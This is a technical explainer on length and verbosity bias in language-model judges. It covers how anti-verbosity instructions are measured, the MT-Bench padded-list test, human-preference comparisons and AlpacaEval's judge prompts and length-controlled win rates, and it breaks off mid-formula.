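# Verbosity and length bias in language-model judges under rubrics that discourage it

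## What it means for a judge to prefer length against its instructions

Developers of language models often use one language model to evaluate another's answers, a practice usually called LLM-as-a-judge. It spread because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check. The verdicts rank systems on public benchmarks and supply feedback for training new models. Many of these judges favour longer answers, sometimes even when the extra length adds no information. In response, some developers instruct the judge to ignore length or to prefer the concise answer. Whether a judge favours length and whether such an instruction changes its verdicts are separate questions, and a study may answer only one of them.

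### Judges, reward models and rubrics

A judge is a language model prompted to compare or score answers that other models wrote. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material to evaluate, $C$ is the context (typically a prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the score, choice or label that comes out. A rule about length is part of $C$. It amounts to a few more words in the input of a model that generates its verdict token by token, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that those words will outweigh whatever else in the input affects the verdict.

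A reward model is trained on preference data to give answers numerical scores, which developers use to select answers or train another model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count both prompted models and reward models as judges, calling the first "generative" and the second "discriminative". In its basic form, a discriminative model takes an instruction and a response and outputs a score. It has no separate input for a rule about length, so any length preference has to come from its training.

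A judge's rubric is the written instructions and criteria it receives. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) use the word more strictly in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, for a set of criteria written in natural language, organised, and split into independent units that can be checked separately. They also distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric requires one overall judgment, an analytic rubric requires a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no items. A rule about length could take any of these forms, as a sentence in a general prompt, a conciseness scale from 1 to 5, or an item such as "the answer does not repeat itself".

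Judges also differ in how they evaluate answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, note that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems, while single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

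The effect of length can depend a good deal on whether a judge compares two answers directly or scores each separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer with more words and more complex vocabulary and asked again. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the preference flipped in 35.2% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly and in 9.25% when it scored them separately. Because the rewrites also changed the vocabulary, length alone may not account for all of the flips.

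### Why a rule about length needs testing

Written principles increasingly reach a model through labels that another model produces. Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, is the standard example. In its preference step, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it, a model produces pairs of responses, a judge decides which response better fits a randomly sampled principle, and those judgments train the model by reinforcement learning. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the mechanics: the feedback model sees a multiple-choice question with options A and B, and the training procedure normalises the log probabilities of the two options into a preference label. If the judge gives the options probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label for A is

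$$q_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

and $q_A$ is the only thing that passes from the principle into training. The original method used such labels for harmlessness and kept human feedback for helpfulness, but the mechanism would be the same for a principle about style. Suppose the sampled principle is "be concise" and A is the padded answer. If $q_A$ is 0.7 with the principle and 0.7 without it, the principle has had no effect on the training target, however clearly someone worded it.

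### Two different rules about length

Length is a count of words or tokens, and verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs. Stating the oven temperature makes a recipe longer but better, while stating it three times makes the recipe verbose. Few people would want a judge to penalize a recipe for including the temperature once, so a rule that mentions only "length" is a little ambiguous.

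Developers write two types of rules about length. A neutrality instruction is usually worded "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," as in several of the prompts for MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions. A conciseness criterion requires the judge to count brevity in an answer's favour, or padding against it.

Neutrality instructions and conciseness criteria differ most clearly on a padded pair, meaning two answers with the same content, one of them lengthened by repetition or filler. The judge should return a tie under a neutrality instruction and pick the shorter answer under a conciseness criterion. A judge that ties on every padded pair therefore follows the neutrality instruction perfectly but fails to apply the conciseness criterion.

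Length bias is a preference for the longer answer that its quality under the stated criteria does not justify, so what counts as bias depends on the rubric. Zhou and colleagues write an ideal verdict as a function of task-related quality alone, $f(\{Q_i\})$, and an actual verdict as a function that also takes in task-irrelevant attributes $Z_i$ and the context $C$. A judge is biased when changes in $Z_i$ or $C$ systematically change its verdicts while every $Q_i$ stays fixed. An instruction to ignore length makes length one of the $Z_i$. If the rubric instead includes a conciseness criterion, padding becomes part of $Q_i$, and a verdict that responds to padding is correct as long as it penalizes it.

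Zhou and colleagues also distinguish bias from error. A judge that prefers a long, wrong solution because it cannot do the arithmetic has misjudged quality, and the solution's length may not have influenced its choice.

### Measuring the preference and the effect of the wording

The signed length score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter:

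$$S = P(\text{longer}) - P(\text{shorter})$$

This quantity runs from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer). Soumik (2026) uses the same quantity to measure verbosity bias in *Judging the Judges*. He asked a model to expand 50 short answers, but 16 of the expansions came out shorter than the originals, so he matched each verdict to the answer that was actually longer by token count.

On padded pairs, the target score is 0 under a neutrality instruction and below 0, ideally −1, under a conciseness criterion. A score slightly below 0 under a neutrality instruction is hard to classify. Soumik expects a quality-sensitive judge to declare a tie or slightly prefer the unpadded answer, since repetition is poor writing whatever one thinks of length.

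The instruction effect is the change in the signed length score when only the anti-verbosity wording is added, with judge and answers unchanged:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

The two numbers can differ. Suppose a judge sees 100 padded pairs twice, first with a plain prompt and then with the same prompt plus a sentence about length.

| Invented verdicts on 100 padded pairs | Longer | Shorter | Tie | Signed length score |
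|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the wording | 70 | 20 | 10 | +0.50 |
| With the wording | 60 | 30 | 10 | +0.30 |

The instruction effect is −0.20, which lowers the score from +0.50 to +0.30, so the judge still favours padding, but less strongly. That reduction is 40% of the distance to the target if the sentence was a neutrality instruction, with a target of 0, and about 13% if it was a conciseness criterion, with a target of −1.

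The uncertainty around an effect of this size depends on whether both rows use the same pairs. If the rows came from two separate samples of 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.12, and an effect of −0.20 would be compatible with no effect. If both rows use the same pairs, and exactly ten verdicts moved from longer to shorter while the rest stayed the same, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the effect is fairly secure. When a study reports only the two totals, readers can't tell how many verdicts switched.

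The score has a couple of blind spots. A judge that ties 100 times and a judge that splits 50–50 both score 0, though only the first has given the right verdict on each pair. Gu and colleagues describe prompts with two, three and four options, and under a two-option prompt, which has no tie, an even split is the best that a neutral judge can do. Even when a tie is available, judges may rarely use it. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. Their four judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of pairwise comparisons, against 84.6% to 93.2% identical scores when they graded the answers singly. (Some of the identical scores may reflect the bluntness of single-answer grading.)

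The score also counts only verdicts, not confidence. If a sentence about length lowers $q_A$ for the padded answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the verdict stays the same and the instruction effect is zero, but training on soft labels would use a noticeably different target.

### What different studies can show

Many tests keep the anti-verbosity wording in the prompt throughout. In the style test by Tripathi and colleagues, for example, both the pairwise and the single-answer prompts contain the neutrality instruction. The pairwise judges still leaned towards prolix answers, most strongly the two 3-billion-parameter models. This is good evidence that a preference can persist despite the instruction, but it doesn't show how much the instruction changed the preference. Someone who saw only the second row of the invented table could not tell whether the score without the wording was +0.50, +0.30 or +0.10,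 the last of which would mean that the wording made the preference stronger.

Studies of natural pairs, in which models simply answered the same question at different lengths, face a different difficulty because longer answers often contain more. An examinee who covers more of the points on a marking scheme will tend to write more words, so even a perfectly fair marker will produce a correlation between length and marks, which can look like length bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended examination questions and then grade the answers against a rubric. Length and score correlated at +0.6 to +0.7 within a question, but the advantage for length disappeared when Lin compared across writers. He treats this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses once the groups are combined.

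Two methods offer a partial remedy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer should win, then compares the judge's accuracy on the two groups. Higher accuracy when the longer answer should win suggests a bias towards length. This controls for which answer is better, though the pairs in one group could still be easier than those in the other. The AlpacaEval leaderboard reports length-controlled win rates, which use regression to estimate what the result would have been if both answers were equally long. Neither method isolates the effect of a sentence in a prompt when applied to that prompt alone.

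Measuring the effect of an instruction against verbosity requires comparing judgments with and without it while keeping everything else the same. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They ran three judges on the same 500 grade-school mathematics items with and without a warning about verbosity bias. With the warning, accuracy went from 0.940 to 0.952 for Claude Opus 4.6 (a net gain of six correct verdicts), from 0.950 to 0.944 for gpt-oss-120b (a net loss of three), and from 0.764 to 0.754 for Gemma 4 26B A4B (a net loss of five). These changes are hard to read as a consistent effect of the warning.

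The comparison still does not measure an instruction effect as defined above. Accuracy counts correct choices, not how often the judge chose the longer or shorter response. The prompt did not allow ties. The warning took several sentences and combined neutrality about length with advice to check the final number. The baseline prompt already told the judge to avoid any potential bias, so the experiment measures what a specific warning adds to a vague one.

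### Over-correction

A rule against verbosity can also cause over-correction, in which a short answer wins although it lacks content that the reader needs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar problem in reward models, where efforts to remove length bias can leave a model preferring concise but incorrect answers to correct ones.

Padded pairs alone cannot distinguish a judge that follows a conciseness criterion from one that merely likes short text. A judge that always picked the shorter text, without reading either, would score −1 on them and appear to comply. Soumik's design can detect such a judge because it also includes 25 pairs in which he cut a full answer, 485 words long on average, to roughly 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The full answer is more complete and should win. A judge that responds to quality will choose it and still score at or below 0 on the padded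 pairs. A judge that merely likes short text will fail only on the truncated pairs. A judge that merely likes long text will choose the full answer but score well above 0 on the padded pairs.

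## MT-Bench: padded answers and a prompt that tells the judge to ignore length

Zheng and colleagues published one of the earliest tests of length bias in language-model judges in June 2023, in the paper that introduced MT-Bench. Their prompt told the judges to ignore length. The three judges, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long obsolete, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth examining in detail because later padding tests share its strengths and some of its gaps.

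### The wording of the prompt

The default pairwise prompt tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The judge first writes a short explanation, then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. It must not let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants affect the verdict.

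Depth and detail usually take more words. A judge that mistakes repetition for detail will reward padding even if it gives no weight to length itself, and the prompt's instruction to ignore length doesn't help it tell the two apart.

Zheng and colleagues give this as their general prompt for pairwise comparison. They don't say which prompt they used for the padding test, but that test is a pairwise comparison and they mention no other prompt for it, so all three judges very likely saw the sentence about length. Their prompt for single-answer grading lists the same six factors but omits that sentence. The 58 human experts who compared MT-Bench answers read nearly the same instructions as the pairwise judge, including the sentence about length.

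### The repetitive-list test

For the padding test, Zheng and colleagues selected 23 model-written answers to MT-Bench questions, each containing a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding new information, then inserted the rephrased list before the original one. A list of five items became a list of ten, with the first five restating the last five. Each judge compared the padded answer with the original and failed if it rated the padded one better.

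| Judge | Padded answer won | Failure rate | Possible signed length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | +0.83 to +0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | +0.83 to +0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% | −0.83 to +0.09 |

The counts and the last column are calculated from the published percentages. Twenty-three answers is a small sample, but the gap between the judges is far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 73% to 98% for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and about 2% to 27% for GPT-4. The researchers also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and every judge returned a tie every time, so the judges were able to use the tie option.

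The signed length scores are ranges because the failure rate doesn't separate ties from wins for the shorter answer. This ambiguity affects only two verdicts each for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, but 21 for GPT-4. GPT-4 followed the neutrality instruction almost perfectly if all 21 were ties, but if all were wins for the original, it strongly preferred the shorter answer, as if the prompt had asked for conciseness. In the only GPT-4 verdict from this test that the paper prints, GPT-4 chose the original, and its stated reason was that the answer was "more concise" and avoided a redundancy.

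That printed example concerns the central dogma of molecular biology. The original answer lists two processes, transcription and translation. The padded answer adds two more items, labelled "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased". GPT-3.5 still called the padded answer more detailed and accurate. Claude-v1 called it more in-depth and also credited it with naming the person who coined the term, although both answers contain the same sentence about Francis Crick. Both explanations are consistent with a judge mistaking repetition for content, though a judge's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its verdict. Such a mistake would be at least partly an error about quality, which Zhou and colleagues distinguish from bias, and the test can't separate it from a simple preference for length.

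Zheng and colleagues don't report the order of the answers in the list test, though the padded answer comes first in the printed example. In a separate test, they gave each judge two similar answers to each of the 80 questions, in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 50.0% and GPT-4 on 30.0%. If the padded answer always came first in the list test, position could account for much of Claude-v1's failure rate. GPT-4's low failure rate would then be somewhat more impressive, since GPT-4 also had some bias toward the first answer.

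### How much the sentence could have helped

Zheng and colleagues ran the list test only with the sentence telling the judge to ignore length. Their results therefore show that judges still preferred padded answers despite the instruction, but not how much the instruction changed that preference.

Even without the missing comparison, the results limit how much the sentence could have helped two of the judges. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers with the sentence in the prompt, so it prevented at most two failures for each, assuming a judge would return the same verdicts on a rerun. On the signed length score, the instruction effect was no more negative than about −0.17, and it may have been zero or even positive.

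GPT-4's result doesn't usefully limit how large an effect the instruction to ignore length could have had. Without the instruction, GPT-4 might have failed on all 23 answers, or it might have spotted the repetition anyway and failed on only the same two.

The paper doesn't test the effect of the sentence about length on its own, but two other comparisons come fairly close. GPT-4 judged the MT-Bench answers both in pairs, with the sentence, and singly, without it. Excluding ties, the two methods agreed on 97% of first-turn verdicts and 95% of second-turn verdicts. This is some reason to think the sentence made little difference to GPT-4 on ordinary answers. But the judging format also changed, and in many pairs one answer was plainly better, so no instruction about style would have changed the verdict.

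In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues also try a shortened prompt that drops the warning about position bias and the request for an explanation. The share of questions on which the verdict stayed the same after swapping the answers fell from 65.0% to 62.5% for GPT-4, from 46.2% to 38.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 23.8% to 22.5% for Claude-v1, or by two, six and one questions out of 80. The warning and the request for an explanation together apparently did little to reduce position bias. Length bias may be different, and they did not run the list test with the shortened prompt.

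### GPT-4 and human preferences in 2023

Padding tests assume that a perfect judge would be indifferent to the added words. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues avoided this assumption in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (October 2023) by using human choices as the standard. They were concerned with training on AI feedback in place of human labels, and they argue that a judge used for this only has to reproduce the human labels, whether or not the humans were right to like longer answers.

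Saito and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4 favours longer answers. They took three creative-writing questions from Zheng and colleagues' collection (a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones) and generated 100 answers to each with Vicuna-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw unless the two verdicts matched. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. For the smartphone question, the pattern was noisy when the answers were of similar length. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

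The comparison with humans used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which a person has marked the better of two assistant responses. The people in this dataset also leaned towards longer responses. GPT-4 agreed with them often when they had chosen the longer response and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues turn this difference into a measure of verbosity bias, adapted from research on fairness between demographic groups:

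$$V = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose longer})$$

A positive value means the judge disagrees with humans mostly on pairs where humans preferred the shorter answer. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 still did better, but by a much smaller margin than on the repetitive lists, where GPT-3.5 failed more than ten times as often.

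A judge that copied the human labels exactly would score 0 on this measure even if the humans had rewarded padding. A judge can also score above 0 without favouring length more than humans do. Suppose humans choose the longer response 60% of the time, and a judge chooses it equally often but on randomly selected pairs. The judge disagrees with humans on 60% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response and 40% of the pairs where they chose the longer one, so $V$ is +0.20. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 could come from such ordinary disagreement. Saito and colleagues also point out that the measure records which response is longer but not by how much, and they recommend plotting agreement against the length difference as well.

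GPT-4 may not have been told to ignore length here. The printed judge prompt begins and ends like the MT-Bench pairwise prompt, but an ellipsis replaces the middle, where the sentence about length would be. The researchers probably reused the whole prompt. If they did, this is a second case of a judge preferring longer answers despite the instruction, again with no run without that sentence for comparison.

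### Twenty-one judges in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), a much larger study, got a very different result on the same benchmark. It tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their verbosity bias ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini.

The measure is a Pearson correlation, from −1 to +1, between the difference in length of the two answers and the judge's verdict. A value of 0 means that the length difference has no linear relationship with the verdict. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs of answers with human verdicts, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. With roughly 4,800 judgments per judge, sampling error alone would produce correlations of around 0.014 in either direction, so even the highest value is indistinguishable from zero.

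Norman and colleagues used one pairwise rubric and do not print its text, so readers can't tell whether it mentioned length. They also had no second rubric to compare it with. The low values might reflect the models, the rubric, the measure or some combination.

The researchers warn against generalising beyond their rubric and their way of measuring length differences, and say they do not claim verbosity bias is solved. They switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, and leave open whether the results would hold with it on. Still, they suggest that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially over two generations of models, and recommend that people who validate judges stop treating it as a leading concern under standard pairwise rubrics. The evidence for a decline is thin, because none of the three judges from the 2023 list test is among the 21, and the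 older figures they cite for contrast are shares of variance from other studies, which are not on the same scale as a correlation.

There is also reason to be suspicious of values so close to zero. *InspectorRAGet* (Fadnis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 MT-Bench judgments and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both the human experts and GPT-4, though it gives no coefficient. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually wrote the longer answer and won, while LLaMA and Alpaca, two weaker models, rarely wrote the longer answer and usually lost. Much of that is presumably a difference in quality, so even a judge with no length bias should show a clearly positive correlation on MT-Bench, simply by agreeing with the experts. The 21 judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the experts had a preference.

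It's hard to see how both findings can be right as they stand. The conflict may be an artefact of combining the two answer orders. If the calculation kept the sign of the length difference fixed when the answers swapped places, while the verdict moved from A to B, the two halves of the data would cancel and every judge would score close to zero. This is only a guess, because Norman and colleagues don't describe the calculation in enough detail to check it. They plan to release the individual judgments, which would settle the question.

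### Why padded and natural pairs give different numbers

Even if the correlations are correct, they do not contradict a high failure rate on padded answers. A simple model of a judge makes this clear. Suppose the judge picks answer A whenever

$$(q_A - q_B) + \lambda\,(L_A - L_B) > 0$$

where $q$ is the quality it sees in an answer, $L$ is the answer's length and $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on length. On a padded pair the quality terms are equal and drop out. Any positive $\lambda$, however small, then makes the padded answer win every time, unless the judge declares a tie when the difference is slight. The failure rate shows whether length tips the balance when nothing else does, and it can reach 100% in a judge that hardly cares about length.

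On natural pairs, the quality terms usually outweigh the length term. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of a point per hundred words and the answers differ by two points in quality, a hundred extra words won't change the verdict. MT-Bench contains many such pairs, since the models that wrote the answers ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Length and the judge's preference could be strongly correlated over these pairs even if $\lambda = 0$, as with the fair examination marker. The correlation could also be near zero in a judge with a real length bias, if the longer answers were slightly worse and the two effects offset each other.

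The numbers also have different baselines. An unbiased judge fails on 0% of padded pairs, but its correlation on natural pairs can be anything, depending on the answers. GPT-4's 8.7% in 2023 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.0103 in 2026 therefore can't be compared to show a trend.

Gu and colleagues note that lengthening an answer may change its fluency, style or perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model) even when it adds no information, so the judge's verdict may reflect something other than length. Testing an instruction about length still requires padded pairs or something close to them, because the instruction is most likely to change a verdict when quality doesn't already decide it.

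Tests of that kind from 2026 still find preferences for added text in some judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed string of padding to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Soumik, also using MT-Bench, found signed length scores on expanded answers that ranged from −0.12 for Claude to +0.44 for the highest-scoring judge.

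## AlpacaEval: how the preference for longer answers varies with the judge's prompt

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2023, allows a comparison of the same model under different prompts, which the MT-Bench padding test does not. Its developers recorded how often various judges preferred the longer of two answers. For the judges that were GPT-4 with different prompts, the rate ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. These judges also differed in output format, settings and how they received the answers, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the whole spread. The prompts that other papers reproduce contain no instruction to ignore length or favour concision.

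### The benchmark and its measure of length preference

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from AlpacaFarm, a system that uses language models to simulate human feedback cheaply. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) drew them from five public test sets. Most are simple, such as a question about the causes of the Great Depression or a request for help with handwriting.

The tested model answers every instruction, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. In the original version, the baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the judge was GPT-4. Version 2.0, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo in both roles and counts the judge's probability of preferring each answer instead of a plain win or loss.

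To choose a judge, the developers ran the candidates on about 650 pairs of answers, each judged by four crowd workers. Their statistics include "Proba. prefer longer", the probability that a judge picks the longer answer when the two differ by more than 30 characters. Thirty characters is about five words, so the measure combines pairs whose answers are close in length with pairs whose lengths differ greatly. If the judge declares no ties on these pairs, a probability $p$ converts to a signed length score of $2p - 1$.

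Because these are natural pairs, the absolute figures are weak evidence about bias. Differences between judges are more informative, since every judge evaluated the same pairs.

### What separates the GPT-4 judges

| GPT-4 judge | What it returns | Order of the answers | Longer answer preferred | Signed length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lmsys_gpt4 | A score from 1 to 10 for each answer, then an explanation | Fixed | 0.74 | +0.48 |
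| improved_aviary_gpt4 | A ranking, at a lower temperature | Random | 0.73 | +0.46 |
| aviary_gpt4 | A ranking, at temperature 0.9 | Fixed | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| alpaca_eval_gpt4 | A ranking, at temperature 0 | Random | 0.68 | +0.36 |
| alpaca_farm_greedy_gpt4 | The preferred answer, for five pairs at once | Random | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Human crowd workers, for comparison | The preferred answer | – | 0.64 | +0.28 |

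The last column is calculated from the one before it. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. With about 650 pairs, each probability has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.74 and 0.60 but could easily explain the one between 0.70 and 0.68.

The lmsys judge has the strongest preference for length, at 0.74. LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench and the early open chat model Vicuna, has published more than one judge prompt. AlpacaEval's description of lmsys_gpt4 fits the older Vicuna prompt but not the MT-Bench prompt, which has the judge explain first and then choose A, B or a tie. *Orca* (2023), a paper on training a smaller model from GPT-4's explanations, reproduces the Vicuna prompt. That prompt tells the judge to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", give two scores out of ten, and only then explain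 them. It also tells the judge to avoid "any potential bias", without naming length. The 0.74 figure is therefore almost certainly not a test of MT-Bench's sentence about length.

The request for detail is an obvious possible cause of the preference for longer answers. *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) uses the Vicuna prompt with and without that request, and links the version with it to GPT-4's bias towards long responses. But lmsys_gpt4 also has a different scoring format from the others, and its answers always appear in the same order. If the longer answer is usually in one position, a preference for that position will look like a preference for length. AlpacaEval's table can't separate these causes.

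Aviary, an open-source tool for running and comparing language models, uses a judge that ranks the answers. When AlpacaEval's developers lowered this judge's temperature and randomised the order of the answers, apparently without changing the prompt's wording, its preference for the longer answer rose from 0.70 to 0.73. This is plausibly because random verdicts pull the figure towards 0.5, so making the judge more consistent would make any preference clearer. The rise is also small enough to be partly chance.

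The comparison here that comes closest to testing the prompt's wording is between the improved Aviary judge, whose preference for longer answers is 0.73, and AlpacaEval's own judge, at 0.68. Both judges rank the answers and see them in random order, and the developers say they edited Aviary's prompt specifically to reduce length bias. The change in signed length score is −0.10.

The edit doesn't seem to have involved any words about length, though. AlpacaEval's description of its judge closely fits a prompt in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). That prompt has the judge rank the models by which responses humans would prefer, and ends with a request for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". It contains nothing about length, detail or concision. If this is the right text, the −0.10 came from some other change to the prompt and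 is not an instruction effect as defined earlier. An appeal to human preference might have moved the judge towards the human figure of 0.64, but this is speculation.

The AlpacaFarm judge, at 0.60, differs from the others in too many ways for its prompt alone to explain the result. Dubois, Li and colleagues gave it worked examples and a guideline on appropriate responses, and it judges five pairs at once. It is also a little less consistent than AlpacaEval's judge: its single verdicts depart from its usual verdict 19.3% of the time, against 14.6%. If those departures were spread evenly over the pairs, the extra noise would lower 0.68 to about 0.66. Most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the guideline or the examples.

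For version 2.0, the developers had the judge return a single token and used its probabilities, mainly to save money, and were surprised that this reduced length bias. Some of the reduction may be arithmetic, since a judge that gives the longer answer a 60% probability now contributes 0.6 of a win instead of a whole one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces a version 2.0 prompt in which the judge explains its choice. The prompt includes an instruction to evaluate "quality and relevance" but no rule about answer length.

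Switching models while keeping the prompt roughly fixed affects the preference for longer answers almost as much as changing the prompt does. With what the developers call essentially the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.65, text-davinci-003 scored 0.70 and ChatGPT scored 0.59. Much of ChatGPT's apparent indifference to length is probably noise, since about a third of its single verdicts differed from its usual verdict on the same pair and it agreed with the human majority only 57.3% of the time.

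Later researchers have added wording against verbosity to both styles of prompt. *RLTHF* (2025) adapts the ranking prompt so that the judge prefers responses that are more helpful and harmless "while being as concise as possible". *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) gives GPT-4o a Vicuna-style prompt with two requests to assess level of detail, followed by "Do not prefer longer response." No two judges in AlpacaEval's table differ only in this kind of wording, so the table can't be used to measure its effect.

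### Human annotators also preferred longer answers

The crowd workers picked the longer answer 64% of the time. The developers also scored a rule that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, almost as often as an individual human agreed with the majority of the other three (65.7%). AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority on 69.2% of pairs.

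The 64% and the 62.2% both measure how often people prefer the longer answer, one over individual verdicts and the other over majorities. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with the majority exactly when the majority prefers the longer answer, so the two figures are not separate pieces of evidence.

The crowd workers may have preferred longer answers because those answers were better, or they may have used length as a shortcut. The developers suspect roughly the latter, because they noticed that these workers often favoured style over factual accuracy. They think the preference may be a flaw in their annotation process and not a true human preference. On AlpacaEval's leaderboard page, they say it is unclear whether more verbose answers are more useful in practice. GPT-4's preference could be partly learned from people with similar habits, or it could reflect the same differences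 in quality. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

If a judge is meant to reproduce crowd workers' choices, it should choose the longer answer as often as they do, at a rate of 0.64. By that standard, lmsys_gpt4 chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points too often, AlpacaEval's judge 4 points too often, and the AlpacaFarm judge 4 points too rarely. If a judge is meant to reward quality, there is no particular reason to aim for 0.64.

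Choosing a judge by its agreement with people can therefore favor one with a stronger length bias. The improved Aviary judge agreed with the human majority on 69.8% of pairs, slightly more often than AlpacaEval's final judge, but it also had a stronger preference for longer answers. In response, the developers advised users to pick a judge with a "Proba. prefer longer" below about 0.7. This practical cut-off still allows a stronger preference for length than the crowd workers showed.

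The human data also cover a narrow range of lengths. Models in AlpacaFarm could write at most 300 tokens, a bit over 200 words, whereas AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 tokens. People who prefer a 150-word answer to a 100-word one may not prefer 1,000 words to 500, so the human figure of 0.64 is a poor guide to how people would judge AlpacaEval's longer answers.

### Asking the answering model for more or less detail

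Once developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could exploit the preference for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how easily this could be done. They kept the same judge and changed the prompt of the model that wrote the answers. In the verbose version, they told the model to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and in the concise version, they told it to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information.

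GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0, so with its ordinary prompt it scores 50% by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% with the verbose prompt and fell to 22.9% with the concise prompt. Other models' win rates also rose with the verbose prompt and fell with the concise one.

| Answering model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
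| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Each cell gives the raw win rate first and the length-controlled win rate second. On the raw figures, Claude 2.1 was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when both had ordinary prompts, but was well ahead when only Claude had the verbose prompt, a one-line change.

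This is strong evidence that a developer could raise a score by asking for longer answers. It is weaker evidence of length bias, because a model that tries to give more detail may add useful information, and a model that tries to be brief may leave some out, despite being told not to. If every verbose answer was longer than the baseline's and every concise answer was shorter, the win rates correspond to signed length scores of about +0.29 for the verbose test and +0.54 for the concise one. Asking for concise answers lowered the win rate more than asking for verbose ones raised it, which could mean that the concise answers lost content, or that extra words matter less once an answer is long.

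### How length-controlled win rates work

Dubois and Galambosi's team calculated length-controlled win rates with a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model is

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

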